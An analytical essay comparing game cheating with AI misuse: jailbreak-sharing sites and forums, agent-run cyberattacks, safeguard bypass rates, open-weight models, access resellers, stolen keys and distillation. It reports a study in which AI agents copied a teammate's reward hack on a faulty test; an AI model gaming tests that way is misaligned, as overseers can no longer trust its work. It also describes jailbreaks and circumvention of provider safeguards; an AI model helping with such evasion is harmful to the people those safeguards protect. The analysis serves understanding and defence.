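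These figures measure how surprising the counts are, not how many people the contagion affected, which the method can't estimate. Kim and Tsvetkova nevertheless call the contagion weak, and their totals give a rough upper limit on the share of exposed players who caught it. About 1.19 million players shared at least one match with a cheater. Even if all 6,161 banned players had started cheating because of that exposure, they would be about one in 190 of those exposed, although cheaters who escaped detection would raise the figure.

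The finding is also less certain than the study's title implies. Kim and Tsvetkova ran eight tests under each definition and chose not to adjust for the number of tests, because they had planned them in advance. A standard correction for eight tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006, and only the result for seeing and suffering combined, under the strict definition, remains significant.

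The estimated start dates are another weakness. The operator published when it banned a player but not when the player began cheating, and for about 70 per cent of cheaters the estimated start was two days before the ban. Some of them had probably started earlier. A player who is already cheating tends to survive until late in a match, see many kills and then lose to one of the few opponents who can still win, such as another cheater. If the estimated start is too late, the count would record this player as an honest one who saw and suffered cheating and then took it up. Kim and Tsvetkova acknowledge that the dating is imprecise, but their two definitions don't address this problem because both use the same start dates.

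An earlier laboratory experiment by Tsvetkova and Michael Macy, in which people could take money from others, also had a different result. Being a victim of theft made people more likely to steal, but merely knowing of thefts did not, and the two together had no additional effect. Kim and Tsvetkova suggest that the separate effects may exist in PUBG too but be too small to detect. Together, the game studies make it likely that cheating spreads to some extent, especially among friends, but the role of grievance remains uncertain.

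### What spreads among people who misuse AI

Up to 99 other players can see someone cheat in a PUBG match, whereas someone who uses a hosted AI model to write fraudulent emails does so in a private session. Misuse of AI therefore has to spread between users outside the service, through forums, chat groups and published software.

The first jailbreaks spread this way openly. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024. Anyone could submit a jailbreak. After a brief check, the site published it, and users voted it up or down according to whether it worked. The most popular jailbreaks appeared at the top. A newcomer didn't need a friend who misused AI or the skill to tell good methods from bad ones.

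For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 jailbreaks and similar weaknesses from online communities between January and May 2025 and tried them on nine commercial models. They report that people share early findings on Reddit, test them together on Discord and store the successful ones on GitHub. New variants often appear within days of a fix. In the tests, however, the methods carried over from one model to another only to a limited extent.

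A jailbreak copied from a forum may therefore fail for someone who uses a different model from the one its inventor used. Models and their safeguards have also changed a lot since May 2025, so the result may no longer hold. More importantly for contagion, Gasmi and colleagues counted methods rather than people. An equivalent of the Steam data would have to show who read a jailbreak and whether they later misused a model, and nobody has published one.

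In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that the operating model of the state-sponsored campaign it had disrupted a year earlier had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", from state services to lone individuals. In most of the operations in its report, AI agents did the scouting, broke in and copied out the data, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. Anthropic adds that anyone can now download public attack frameworks that reproduce much of the same setup.

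"Proliferated" suggests that others copied the first group, but as with the friendship studies, the evidence doesn't show that they did. Hackers who had never heard of the 2025 campaign could have arrived at the same method once models became good enough to run long tasks, much as two Danish players might start cheating without knowing each other. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters followed a common sequence from stolen passwords to ransom demands, yet seemed to have their own tools and routines. A shared goal and a capable model might be enough to explain this pattern, but so might advice passed between members. Since the report covers only notable cases, "every class" means that some attackers of each kind worked this way, not that most did.

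The public frameworks are better evidence of copying, because unconnected attackers who run the same downloaded program did not each invent it. This kind of spread also does not require attackers to know each other. In Aion, cheating seems to have spread mainly between characters who traded and fought together, whereas anyone can download a published framework. Sellers are another route in both fields, since a customer can buy a cheat or access to a model without knowing any other offender.

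### Copying without a grievance

Retaliation may be half of the mechanism that spreads cheating in PUBG, but it is unlikely to spread AI misuse. A PUBG player who loses to a cheater knows roughly what happened, is already in the game and can get a cheat that evening. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking espionage group diverted hotel guests' Wi-Fi traffic to its own servers, and the guests had no reason to suspect that AI was involved. Even a guest who found out would be unlikely to respond by spying on strangers. Few fraud victims take up fraud themselves, though they may want their money back or the fraudster in prison.

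Homework is a partial exception. Kim and Tsvetkova expect more cheating where teachers grade students against one another, because each cheater then lowers everyone else's marks. A student who loses a place to classmates with AI-written essays has both seen the misuse and suffered from it, and can immediately do the same. Homework would be a good setting to test whether their result holds outside games.

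AI agents can readily copy a cheat even when they have no loss to avenge. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which the agents, not their users, cheated. Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by breaking its instructions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid assigned the agents to their teams, so cheaters choosing each other as teammates can't explain the difference. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat. People risk bans and prosecution, so these rates don't show how readily a person would copy a cheat.

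If copying matters more than retaliation, some of the remedies proposed for games are less useful for AI. Kim and Tsvetkova suggest paying special attention to players who have repeatedly seen and suffered cheating, and arranging matches so that fewer players do. An AI provider has no such group among its customers. Ki and colleagues would concentrate on the few influential spreaders, which makes sense when a habit passes through personal contact, but banning someone who has published a method in a file leaves every copy in circulation. Providers can do more by monitoring the places where methods appear, as Gasmi and colleagues propose, and testing each new method on their own models before many people use it.

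## Exploits, repairs and who controls the software

Once an operator has learned how a new method works, it has to repair the flaw, which can take minutes or months. In games, the flaw is in code and settings that the operator's own staff wrote. Repairs are harder for AI companies because nobody wrote a model's behaviour line by line, and a company that has published a model's weights can't repair the copies other people have downloaded.

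### The doll trade in Habitat

In 1985 Lucasfilm Games began work on Habitat, a graphical virtual world for the Commodore 64 home computer. *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat* (Morningstar and Farmer, 1990) describes how a few players got rich there overnight. New players started with 2,000 tokens, the local money. They could buy goods from vending machines, each with its own prices, and sell them to pawn machines, which were meant to pay less than the purchase price. But the designers had mistakenly set two vending machine prices too low. One machine sold dolls for 75 tokens when the pawn machines paid 100. Another, across town, sold crystal balls for 18,000 tokens when the pawn machines paid 30,000.

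A newcomer with 2,000 tokens could buy 26 dolls for 1,950 and pawn them for 2,600, ending up with 2,650. The table continues the calculation, assuming the player can carry any number of items and always buys as many as possible.

| Trip | Bought | Tokens after pawning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 dolls | 2,650 |
| 2 | 35 dolls | 3,525 |
| 4 | 62 dolls | 6,250 |
| 8 | 197 dolls | 19,725 |
| 9 | 1 crystal ball | 31,725 |
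| 12 | 3 crystal balls | 103,725 |
| 14 | 9 crystal balls | 271,725 |

The real players probably needed more trips. *Habitat Anecdotes*, another account of the trade, says they bought boxes first and the work took many hours. By the next morning, at least three of them had hundreds of thousands of tokens each, and the game world had five times as much money in it as the day before.

The operators noticed only because a daily report listed the money supply. They suspected a software bug and wrote to the two richest players, who replied that they had earned the money fairly and wouldn't say how. The operators pleaded with them until they explained, then corrected the prices. The players kept their fortunes and spent them on treasure hunts for everyone else.

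Every machine in this story worked as designed, so the software had no error to report. The flaw was in the relation between two prices, which made it easy to repair. The staff only had to change the prices, and they could check every other item for the same mistake.

### Copied gold and copied chests

Flaws in a game's code can take much longer to repair. Each Ultima Online server divided its map among several programs. When a player crossed a border between two areas, the game copied the character and everything it carried from one program to the other, then destroyed the original. In Ultima Codex's *The Time the “Ultima Online” Team Burned Down Dupers’ Houses*, Tim Cotten, who later became a developer of the game, describes watching two players exploit this in 1997. They handled a chest while both were crossing the border, and each ended up with the chest and its contents, essentially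 because the game had made the copy but failed to remove the original.

Simpson (1999), in *The In-game Economics of Ultima Online*, reports that a server fault let players clone gold and the ingredients for magic spells, and that counterfeiting was rampant for the first several months. Estimates of the resulting inflation range from a factor of hundreds of thousands to a factor of millions. Players fell back on barter and charity, then returned to gold once the programmers had fixed the fault, probably because houses and spell ingredients were priced only in gold. The damage was limited to the few worlds that existed at the time.

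The programmers had found the fault quickly but took a long time to repair it. Simpson generalises this into "Hacker's Law", which holds that players will always find exploits faster than developers can fix them. The game had about 100,000 players, who shared discoveries on thousands of fan pages within hours, and often only one programmer understood the code well enough to change it. The law is too strong, because the Habitat staff corrected their prices soon after they learned of the trick. It applies better to faults deep in the code than to wrong settings.

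Hyperinflation alone doesn't prove that players were copying money. The later MMO Asheron's Call also went through hyperinflation and an economic collapse, which Marketplace blames on operators who knew nothing about economics.

An operator who discovers copied goods can restore a backup, delete the copies or leave them in circulation. Restoring a backup, known as a rollback, removes every copy made since the backup, along with everything honest players have done since then. A rollback would have erased one night's play in Habitat, but in Ultima Online, where counterfeiting had gone on for months, it would have erased nearly everything most players had.

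Cotten, a developer on Ultima Online, found that deleting only the copied items would also have hurt innocent people. He built a hidden registry of the game's rarest items that marked copies in a way only the staff could see. According to PC Gamer's *'It felt fantastic'*, he wanted to delete every copy it revealed, but management and customer service objected that the copiers had already sold most of them to players who paid with honestly earned gold. Deletion would have hit hundreds or thousands of people on each server, and many might have quit.

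The team therefore went after the organised copiers, who sold the goods for gold, which they then sold for cash. It banned them all at once and replaced dozens of their houses with burning rubble. As a side effect, players then competed for the vacant building plots. Management told the team never to do it again, though Cotten had enjoyed the day enormously.

Tolerating the copies was reasonable for rare items, which mostly gave their owners something to show off. It would have been a bad choice for gold while the bug remained unfixed, because every new coin reduced the value of everyone else's.

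### What server authority cannot stop

The most important rule for Habitat's designers was that the server must never assume that anything a player's computer reports is true. Programmers call this design server authority, meaning that the server decides every result. The designers even left out combat that depended on joystick skill, because players could have forged their hits. They broke the rule for a few features where they thought cheating would do no harm, but Morningstar and Farmer admit that players took the trouble to cheat in exactly those features.

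Server authority prevents forged results, but it doesn't protect against bad rules. The server itself carried out the doll trades in Habitat and made the extra gold in Ultima Online. Ultima Online also let players hire vendors, computer-controlled shop assistants who sold goods while their owner was offline. Thieves couldn't rob a vendor, and at first its fee did not depend on the asking price, so some players set prices that nobody would pay and used their vendors as safes. The designers ended this by basing the fee on the asking price, which made it expensive to store overpriced goods with a vendor.

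The other gap is that a server can't identify who or what produced a permitted command. Many Ultima Online players used macros, programs that replay mouse movements and clicks, to make goods around the clock. The server received the same clicks that a player working by hand would have sent. Simpson describes honest players who complained bitterly about macros and then used the complaint to justify cheating themselves. Kim and Tsvetkova later looked in PUBG for this combination of seeing cheating and being harmed by it.

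The designers responded by limiting how much gold players could make with macros. Computer-run shopkeepers would buy unwanted goods such as shirts, but only about ten an hour. Someone who left a macro running all night could still sell more than an ordinary player, but no longer an unlimited amount.

A limit of this kind doesn't work against an aimbot. The cheat sends the server a valid command to fire in a certain direction, and the server correctly calculates a hit. Capping the number of accurate shots would punish the best players. Shooter games therefore also rely on anti-cheat programs on the player's machine and on statistics about how people play.

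### Repairing a hosted model

A hosted AI model runs on servers the provider controls, so the provider can replace the model, block an answer or close an account without asking anyone to install an update.

When a provider repairs a hosted model, every customer gets the repaired version at once, whereas software on users' own machines stays vulnerable until the update arrives. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how dangerous that delay has become. They gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

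The repair itself is difficult. A model learns when to help and when to refuse through training, which adjusts billions of weights together. No line of code contains the rule against writing ransomware, so the provider can't fix a failure by correcting one. The provider can train the model further on examples of the failure, which usually changes how it responds to similar requests. But nobody can tell from the new weights which other jailbreaks still work or which innocent requests the model will now refuse.

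Tests can't show that a model has no exploits left either. The Habitat staff could have compared every item's price with its pawn value and confirmed that no gap remained. A model has far too many possible inputs to check them all. If it reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> possible messages of only 100 pieces. Providers can test only a tiny sample of them, and users can look for exploits in the rest.

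A jailbreak also resembles a macro more than a forged hit, because the provider receives an ordinary message from an account in good standing. The same message may be harmless when someone else sends it. A request to find a weakness in software looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or from an attacker.

Providers therefore add defences outside the model, such as classifiers that check requests and answers. Staff can replace a classifier without retraining the model, so this part of the system is more like ordinary software. However, a classifier is usually a trained model too, and it also makes mistakes.

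Safeguards can still make a large difference. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report simulated tests at Anthropic in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The gap is too wide to dismiss, although Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and a defence that stops simple techniques may not stop a determined expert.

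Even a good repair cannot remove anything that has already left the provider's servers. Ultima Online's copied chests stayed in the operator's database, where staff could find them and chose to leave most of them in place. Malware that a model wrote last week is on the attacker's machine, and rolling back the model will not remove it.

### Open-weight models and how far they trail

Once a model's weights are public, "no lab can enforce a guardrail", according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Users can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and they can keep the old version if the developer publishes a safer one. The developer has no account to ban. A company that rents out access to the model can turn a customer away, but the customer can run the same weights elsewhere.

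This limits the value of safeguards that a developer trains into such a model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and found that its safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks, but that it might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. That resistance is useful to a business that offers the model to its own customers, but does little against a criminal who holds the weights and can change them.

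A provider that keeps its own model on its servers therefore controls an ability only until an open-weight model has it too. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated the delay on 3 December. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on an index of general ability. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

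The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months on 16 October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind that figure in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's index of cyber ability, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had by then reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

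Both estimates count back from the day of the calculation, so they grow by a day for every day that passes without a better open-weight model. The delay at the moment the weights came out is more useful for measuring how long a provider's control lasted.

| Open-weight model | Ability measured | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on the date of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days | 93 days (3 December 2026) |
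| Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days | 177 days (3 December 2026) |
| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | About 4 to 5 months | 6 to 7 months (16 October 2026) |

The figure of four to five months for GLM-5.3 is the time from March or April to its release in August. It agrees fairly well with a direct comparison of release dates by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two slightly older open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months before them, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Epoch's estimate, so the cyber lag may have shrunk since October.

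Some of these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public data but by eight to ten months on tests with private data. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for a test they have seen.

A four-month lag between closed and open models means that a safeguard that takes a month to repair will effectively restrict that ability for only about three months afterwards. After that, anyone it stops can get much the same help from an open model that nobody can update. The provider still controls the newest and strongest abilities of its models, because closed models keep improving too. But it no longer controls access to last year's abilities, which are enough for offences such as writing a plausible scam email.

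A company can gain time by restricting a model when it first appears. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. By September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that comparable models had arrived, referring to GLM-5.3. Epoch's scores suggest that GLM-5.3 was slightly weaker, at 160 to Mythos Preview's 165, but the head start lasted only months.

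Such restrictions can help defenders even if they last only a few months. Defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a similar model. Uren (2026) underrated this benefit in June, arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models were already too good for such restrictions to matter. However, users aren't protected from a flaw until they install the repair, and the Firefox experiment shows that an attacker with an open-weight model can use the published fix as a guide before they do.

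## The trade in cheats and in AI access

Players don't need to understand an anti-cheat program to get past it, because dozens of websites rent out cheats by the day or month. Similarly, people who can't or won't open an account with an AI provider buy access to its models from someone else. The cheat market is easier to study, because researchers can compare the prices of cheats with the strength of the defences.

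### What the cheat sites sell and earn

In *Anti-Cheat*, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) surveyed websites that sell cheats for PC shooters. They started with about 20 sites from Google searches and used a web traffic service to find similar ones until no new names turned up. They left out small sites. They also left out Chinese and Korean sites, partly because the laws on cheats are different in those countries. That left 80 sites, mostly in Europe and North America.

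The sites work like ordinary online shops. Customers subscribe for anything from a day to three months, at $10 to $240 a month, and pay by card, PayPal or cryptocurrency. Nearly every package combines an aimbot with a display that shows enemies through walls. Many sites publish customer reviews, and most have a status page showing whether each cheat currently works. Collins and colleagues saw no scams or malware on the popular sites, and think sellers earn more from subscriptions than they could by robbing their customers. But the researchers avoided buying and running cheats in live games, so their finding is more about the shops than the products.

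None of the shops publishes accounts, so the researchers estimated revenue from web traffic:

monthly revenue = monthly visits × share of visits that end in a purchase × average price of a month's access

The visit counts are from August to October 2023. The researchers assumed that 0.7 to 4 per cent of visits led to a purchase, a standard range for online shops. Sky Cheats had 197,463 visits a month, which gives 1,382 to 7,899 buyers. At the site's average price of $92.43, they would have paid between $128,000 and $730,000 a month. The table applies the same formula to two more of the sites.

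| Site | Monthly visits | Average monthly price | Estimated buyers | Estimated monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine Owning | 509,720 | $13.80 | 3,568–20,389 | $49,000–$281,000 |
| Sky Cheats | 197,463 | $92.43 | 1,382–7,899 | $128,000–$730,000 |
| Veteran Cheats | 45,452 | $128.02 | 318–1,818 | $41,000–$233,000 |

Collins and colleagues estimate that all 80 sites together have 30,000 to 174,000 buyers a month and revenue of $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. That is about $35 per buyer per month.

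The formula could easily overestimate, because a subscriber who checks the status page every evening adds 30 visits a month but buys only once. It also assumes that everyone pays the average price for a full month, although some people take a one-day trial and cheap cheats may outsell expensive ones.

Payment records from a lawsuit suggest that the formula can also underestimate sales. Veteran Cheats sold 5,848 cheats for the game Destiny 2 in 19 months, but the formula would have given at most 3,699. The researchers also counted customers in two sites' groups on the chat service Discord. They compared both counts with the same estimate of 1,045 to 5,971 buyers, although one site had less than a sixth of the other's traffic. The visits in their own table give an estimate of 1,382 to 7,899 buyers for Sky Cheats, where they found 1,681 customers online, and 218 to 1,244 for Cheat Army, where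 they found 1,188. Both counts still fit, one near the bottom of its range and the other near the top. The total is therefore probably right to within a factor of several, which is enough to show that cheat selling is a real business but not to track its growth.

*Watching the Watchers*, a 2025 conference talk by Collins, Muench and Chothia, puts the number of people using cheats from these sites at roughly 174,000 at any time, with prices of $12 to $220 a month and revenue of about $5 million a year for the top sites. These figures don't show growth either, because 174,000 is the upper end of the 2024 estimate and the slides repeat the 2023 traffic figures.

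### Do stronger defences make cheats dearer?

Collins and colleagues also tested the anti-cheat programs of 11 popular shooters. Their 14 tests included altering the game's files, inserting harmless code into the running game, opening tools that cheat developers use, and loading code into the Windows kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and has more power over the machine than ordinary programs do. The researchers recorded whether the anti-cheat blocked each attempt, crashed the game or banned the account, and ranked the games by the results, placing those with harsher punishments higher.

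They then averaged the price of each game's cheats across 21 sites. They also followed the status pages of nine sites for 37 days to calculate uptime, the share of time that a cheat was working.

| Game, strongest defences first | Where the anti-cheat runs | Average uptime of cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from start-up | 50.0% |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 69.8% |
| Battlefield 2042 | Kernel | 87.7% |
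| Rainbow Six Siege | Kernel | 83.3% |
| The Finals | Kernel | 83.4% |
| Overwatch 2 | Ordinary program | 73.8% |
| Apex Legends | Kernel | 77.2% |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 72.4% |
| Counter-Strike 2 (tied) | Ordinary program | 86.2% |
| Team Fortress 2 (tied) | Ordinary program | 100% (one cheat) |
| Battlefield 1 | Mostly on the server | 98.0% |

Games with stronger defences had more expensive cheats (a correlation of 0.948) with lower uptime (-0.765). A correlation of 1 or -1 means an exact linear relationship, and 0 means none. Price had almost no correlation with the number of players (-0.101). In the University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market*, Chothia said that no game has an unbreakable anti-cheat, but that cheaters pay a lot more where the defences are stronger.

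Eleven games is a small sample, and the researchers did no significance test. They treated any correlation above 0.5 as significant, but with 11 games a correlation must be about 0.6 to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. Both main results pass. A standard calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.81 to 0.99 for price, which is a strong relation. The interval for uptime is -0.31 to -0.94, so that relation could be anything from weak to very strong. The true intervals are wider, because the 11 games aren't independent. Fortnite, The Finals and Apex Legends all use Easy Anti-Cheat, for example, and Counter-Strike 2 and Team Fortress 2 share Valve's program.

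The uptime result depends on the games at the two ends of the table. Among the six in the middle, from Battlefield 2042 to Warzone, cheats for the better-defended games tended to work more of the time. So very strong defences like Valorant's seem to keep cheats offline, but the data don't show that a moderate improvement would.

The price result is more reliable, but the figure of 0.948 overstates its strength. When Collins and colleagues used the price of each cheat separately, differences between sites obscured the pattern, and they switched to one average per game. Averaging hides this variation, so a game's defences predict the price of a single cheat much less well than they predict the average. The averages may also reflect which sites sell cheats for which games, if the cheaper sites don't sell any for Valorant.

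At least two of the study's smaller correlations must be wrong. Defence strength and price rise together so closely that they can't have clearly opposite correlations with a third quantity, yet the reported correlations are opposite for both the number of cheats on sale (0.358 and -0.398) and the age of the game (-0.297 and 0.443). Someone probably mistyped a sign in each case. The main conclusion doesn't depend on these numbers, but repeating the study with more games would be useful.

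The tests also missed detection on the server. Battlefield 1 relies mostly on statistical analysis of how people play, and Counter-Strike 2 reportedly uses machine learning to spot suspicious play. The tests triggered neither system, and both games ranked near the bottom. The researchers also used their own code, so anti-cheats got no credit for recognising known cheats.

Even with these flaws, strong defences probably make cheats more expensive, because the seller has to do more work and repeat it after updates. After one update to The Finals, half of the cheats the researchers were following went down within a day. Causation may also run the other way, if companies invest most in defence where cheats are already lucrative. Prices also don't measure how many players cheat, and the study doesn't show how many gave up because of the cost.

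### Gold farming

Gold farming, the business of the currency sellers whom CCP banned from EVE Online, is an older trade. Richard Heeks, who studies technology in developing countries, estimated in 2008 that about 400,000 people, mostly in China, worked as gold farmers for an average of $145 a month. He put the market at $500 million a year but thought it could be more than twice that. The higher figure seems more likely, because wages alone would come to nearly $700 million a year.

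Brian Keegan and colleagues, in *Dark Gold* (2010), mapped who traded with whom in EverQuest II. They found that go-betweens masked the gold farmers' distinctive behaviour, and that the network was structured much like a real drug-trafficking ring.

Gold farmers sold ordinary in-game gold that buyers could have earned by playing. The sellers' offence was in how they produced and sold it, so gold farming is a better guide than cheat selling to the main trade in AI access.

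### Access resellers

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and customers there can't reach OpenAI's API directly either. Access resellers forward these customers' requests to the provider through accounts or keys that the resellers don't hold legitimately, and pass back the answers.

Chinese developers call these services "transfer stations". In ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, the researcher Zilan Qian describes a market that operates openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao, with prices as low as 10 per cent of Anthropic's. Public lists rank the larger stations by current price and uptime, which cheat buyers also want to know. According to ChinaTalk, the customers include many kinds of people who want more advanced models or tools, not only AI researchers.

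A reseller who paid Anthropic's full price couldn't charge a tenth of it for long. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports that, according to Qian, resellers can charge so little because they use stolen credentials, substitute other models for the advertised one, and sell users' prompts and answers as training data.

Discounts look smaller at services aimed at English speakers. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 services that took cards or PayPal and offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, including one that charged half. Nine charged about the same and one charged more. Wu and colleagues don't name the services, and some may be legitimate businesses that customers use to reach several providers through one account. The study also left out services that had no English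 interface or took only cryptocurrency, so the sample is weak evidence about the Chinese market.

### What the buyer receives

A cheat buyer finds out in the first match whether the aimbot works. Buyers of resold AI access have a much harder time telling whether an answer came from the advertised model, and many resellers seem to take advantage of this.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 resellers of AI access whose services researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 have since closed. The team tested eight models at each of three popular resellers by sending each model a set of questions and comparing the style of its answers with answers from known models. In 11 of the 24 tests, the answers didn't match the advertised model. One reseller charged about seven times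 the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and appeared to supply Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Some of the 11 may be mistakes. At two resellers, the test identified "GPT-5" as GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but the model being sold scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a small model should have done far worse. Their method was right 96 per cent of the time in a trial with known models, but the trial covered only six set-ups.

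Even the right model can perform badly through a reseller. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84 per cent to about 37 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

Wu and colleagues compared answers from their 20 services with answers from the official APIs. They flagged differences at seven of the ten cheaper services and two of the ten more expensive ones. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so it only suggests that cheap services are worse. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and loss of accuracy, but they could easily have missed one with only 24 combinations from three resellers. On present evidence, a buyer can't assume that a high price means good quality.

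The bill can be misleading too. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. For one question to GPT-6 Astra, the official API counted 36 tokens of input, while one reseller reported 4,418. The reseller classed 4,224 of these as cached, or stored from earlier requests, and charged a tenth of the normal rate for them, but the input still cost about 17 times what 36 tokens would have cost at its prices. Even a 90 per cent discount wouldn't offset that, although the extra tokens would matter much less on a long request. Wu and colleagues confirmed from the account balance that the reseller charged for the tokens it reported. They couldn't tell whether it had added hidden instructions to the question or just inflated the count.

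This contrasts sharply with the cheat shops, where Collins and colleagues saw no scams. Reviews and repeat business keep a seller fairly honest only if customers can judge the product. Websites that test AI resellers have begun to appear, and may eventually help buyers judge AI access as reviews and status pages help them judge cheats.

### Stolen keys and saved conversations

An API key is attractive to thieves because it works from anywhere and the owner gets the bill. Some thieves collect keys in bulk. Anthropic's September report describes a French-speaking hacker who used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords, keys and any other credentials that developers had left in the code. A program sorted the working ones into more than 100 categories, and the hacker used many of them to break into companies.

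Other attackers target the systems where companies store their AI keys. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in LiteLLM, software that routes a company's requests to several AI providers. Within 36 hours of the flaw's disclosure, attackers were using it against databases that held keys for those providers.

Resellers also open their own accounts with false identities and stolen cards. They have often exploited programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups. Anthropic says it has since tightened its checks on these programmes.

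Resellers can read everything their customers send and receive, and Anthropic reports that many also save these conversations without telling the customers and sell them to AI developers. It says that the Chinese company SenseTime trained a model partly on conversations from such resellers. It also accuses MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of running a reseller through a shell company to collect conversations. Part of the evidence is that the service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. This suggests a link, but a reseller unconnected to MiniMax might make the same choice because those models sell best.

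A seller who charges a tenth of the official price may therefore be making up the difference by selling customers' data. Gold farmers received only money from their customers, so they had no such data to sell.

### Distillation on an industrial scale

The resellers' largest customers appear to be AI developers. Distillation requires a great many answers from the stronger model, and developers excluded by its provider have to get them through other people's accounts.

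Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

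The September report covers seven Chinese companies and gives much larger numbers. The daily averages in the table assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
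| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or at most about 860 each. Each request told Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer, and Alibaba used the transcripts to train its Qwen models. After Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another group. Some accounts in that second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the rival developers seem to have shared suppliers.

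Moonshot and DeepSeek are also said to have passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. A user who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi exposed internal code and working credentials from several large Chinese companies. These customers paid for the weaker model and got the stronger one, the reverse of the usual reseller fraud, but they too had no way of knowing.

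The increase from 16 million exchanges to about 190 million doesn't prove that distillation grew twelvefold. The reports cover different companies, the February report gives no dates for its counts, and Anthropic may have become better at detection. An exchange also isn't necessarily a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up transcripts it had already collected.

These figures also come from a single company with a stake in the matter. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses, and it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. It says it traced the accounts through network addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other companies, but outsiders can't check most of this. Google's threat researchers also report an increase in distillation attacks over the past year, which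 makes the general trend more credible but doesn't confirm the number for any one company.

### Breaking a defence and borrowing an account

A cheat is useful only if it defeats the game's defences, so the seller has to adapt it whenever those defences change. A reseller of AI access mostly sells the ordinary service, but gets around the provider's decision about who may use the model. Customers send normal requests, and if these reach the real model, its safeguards still apply.

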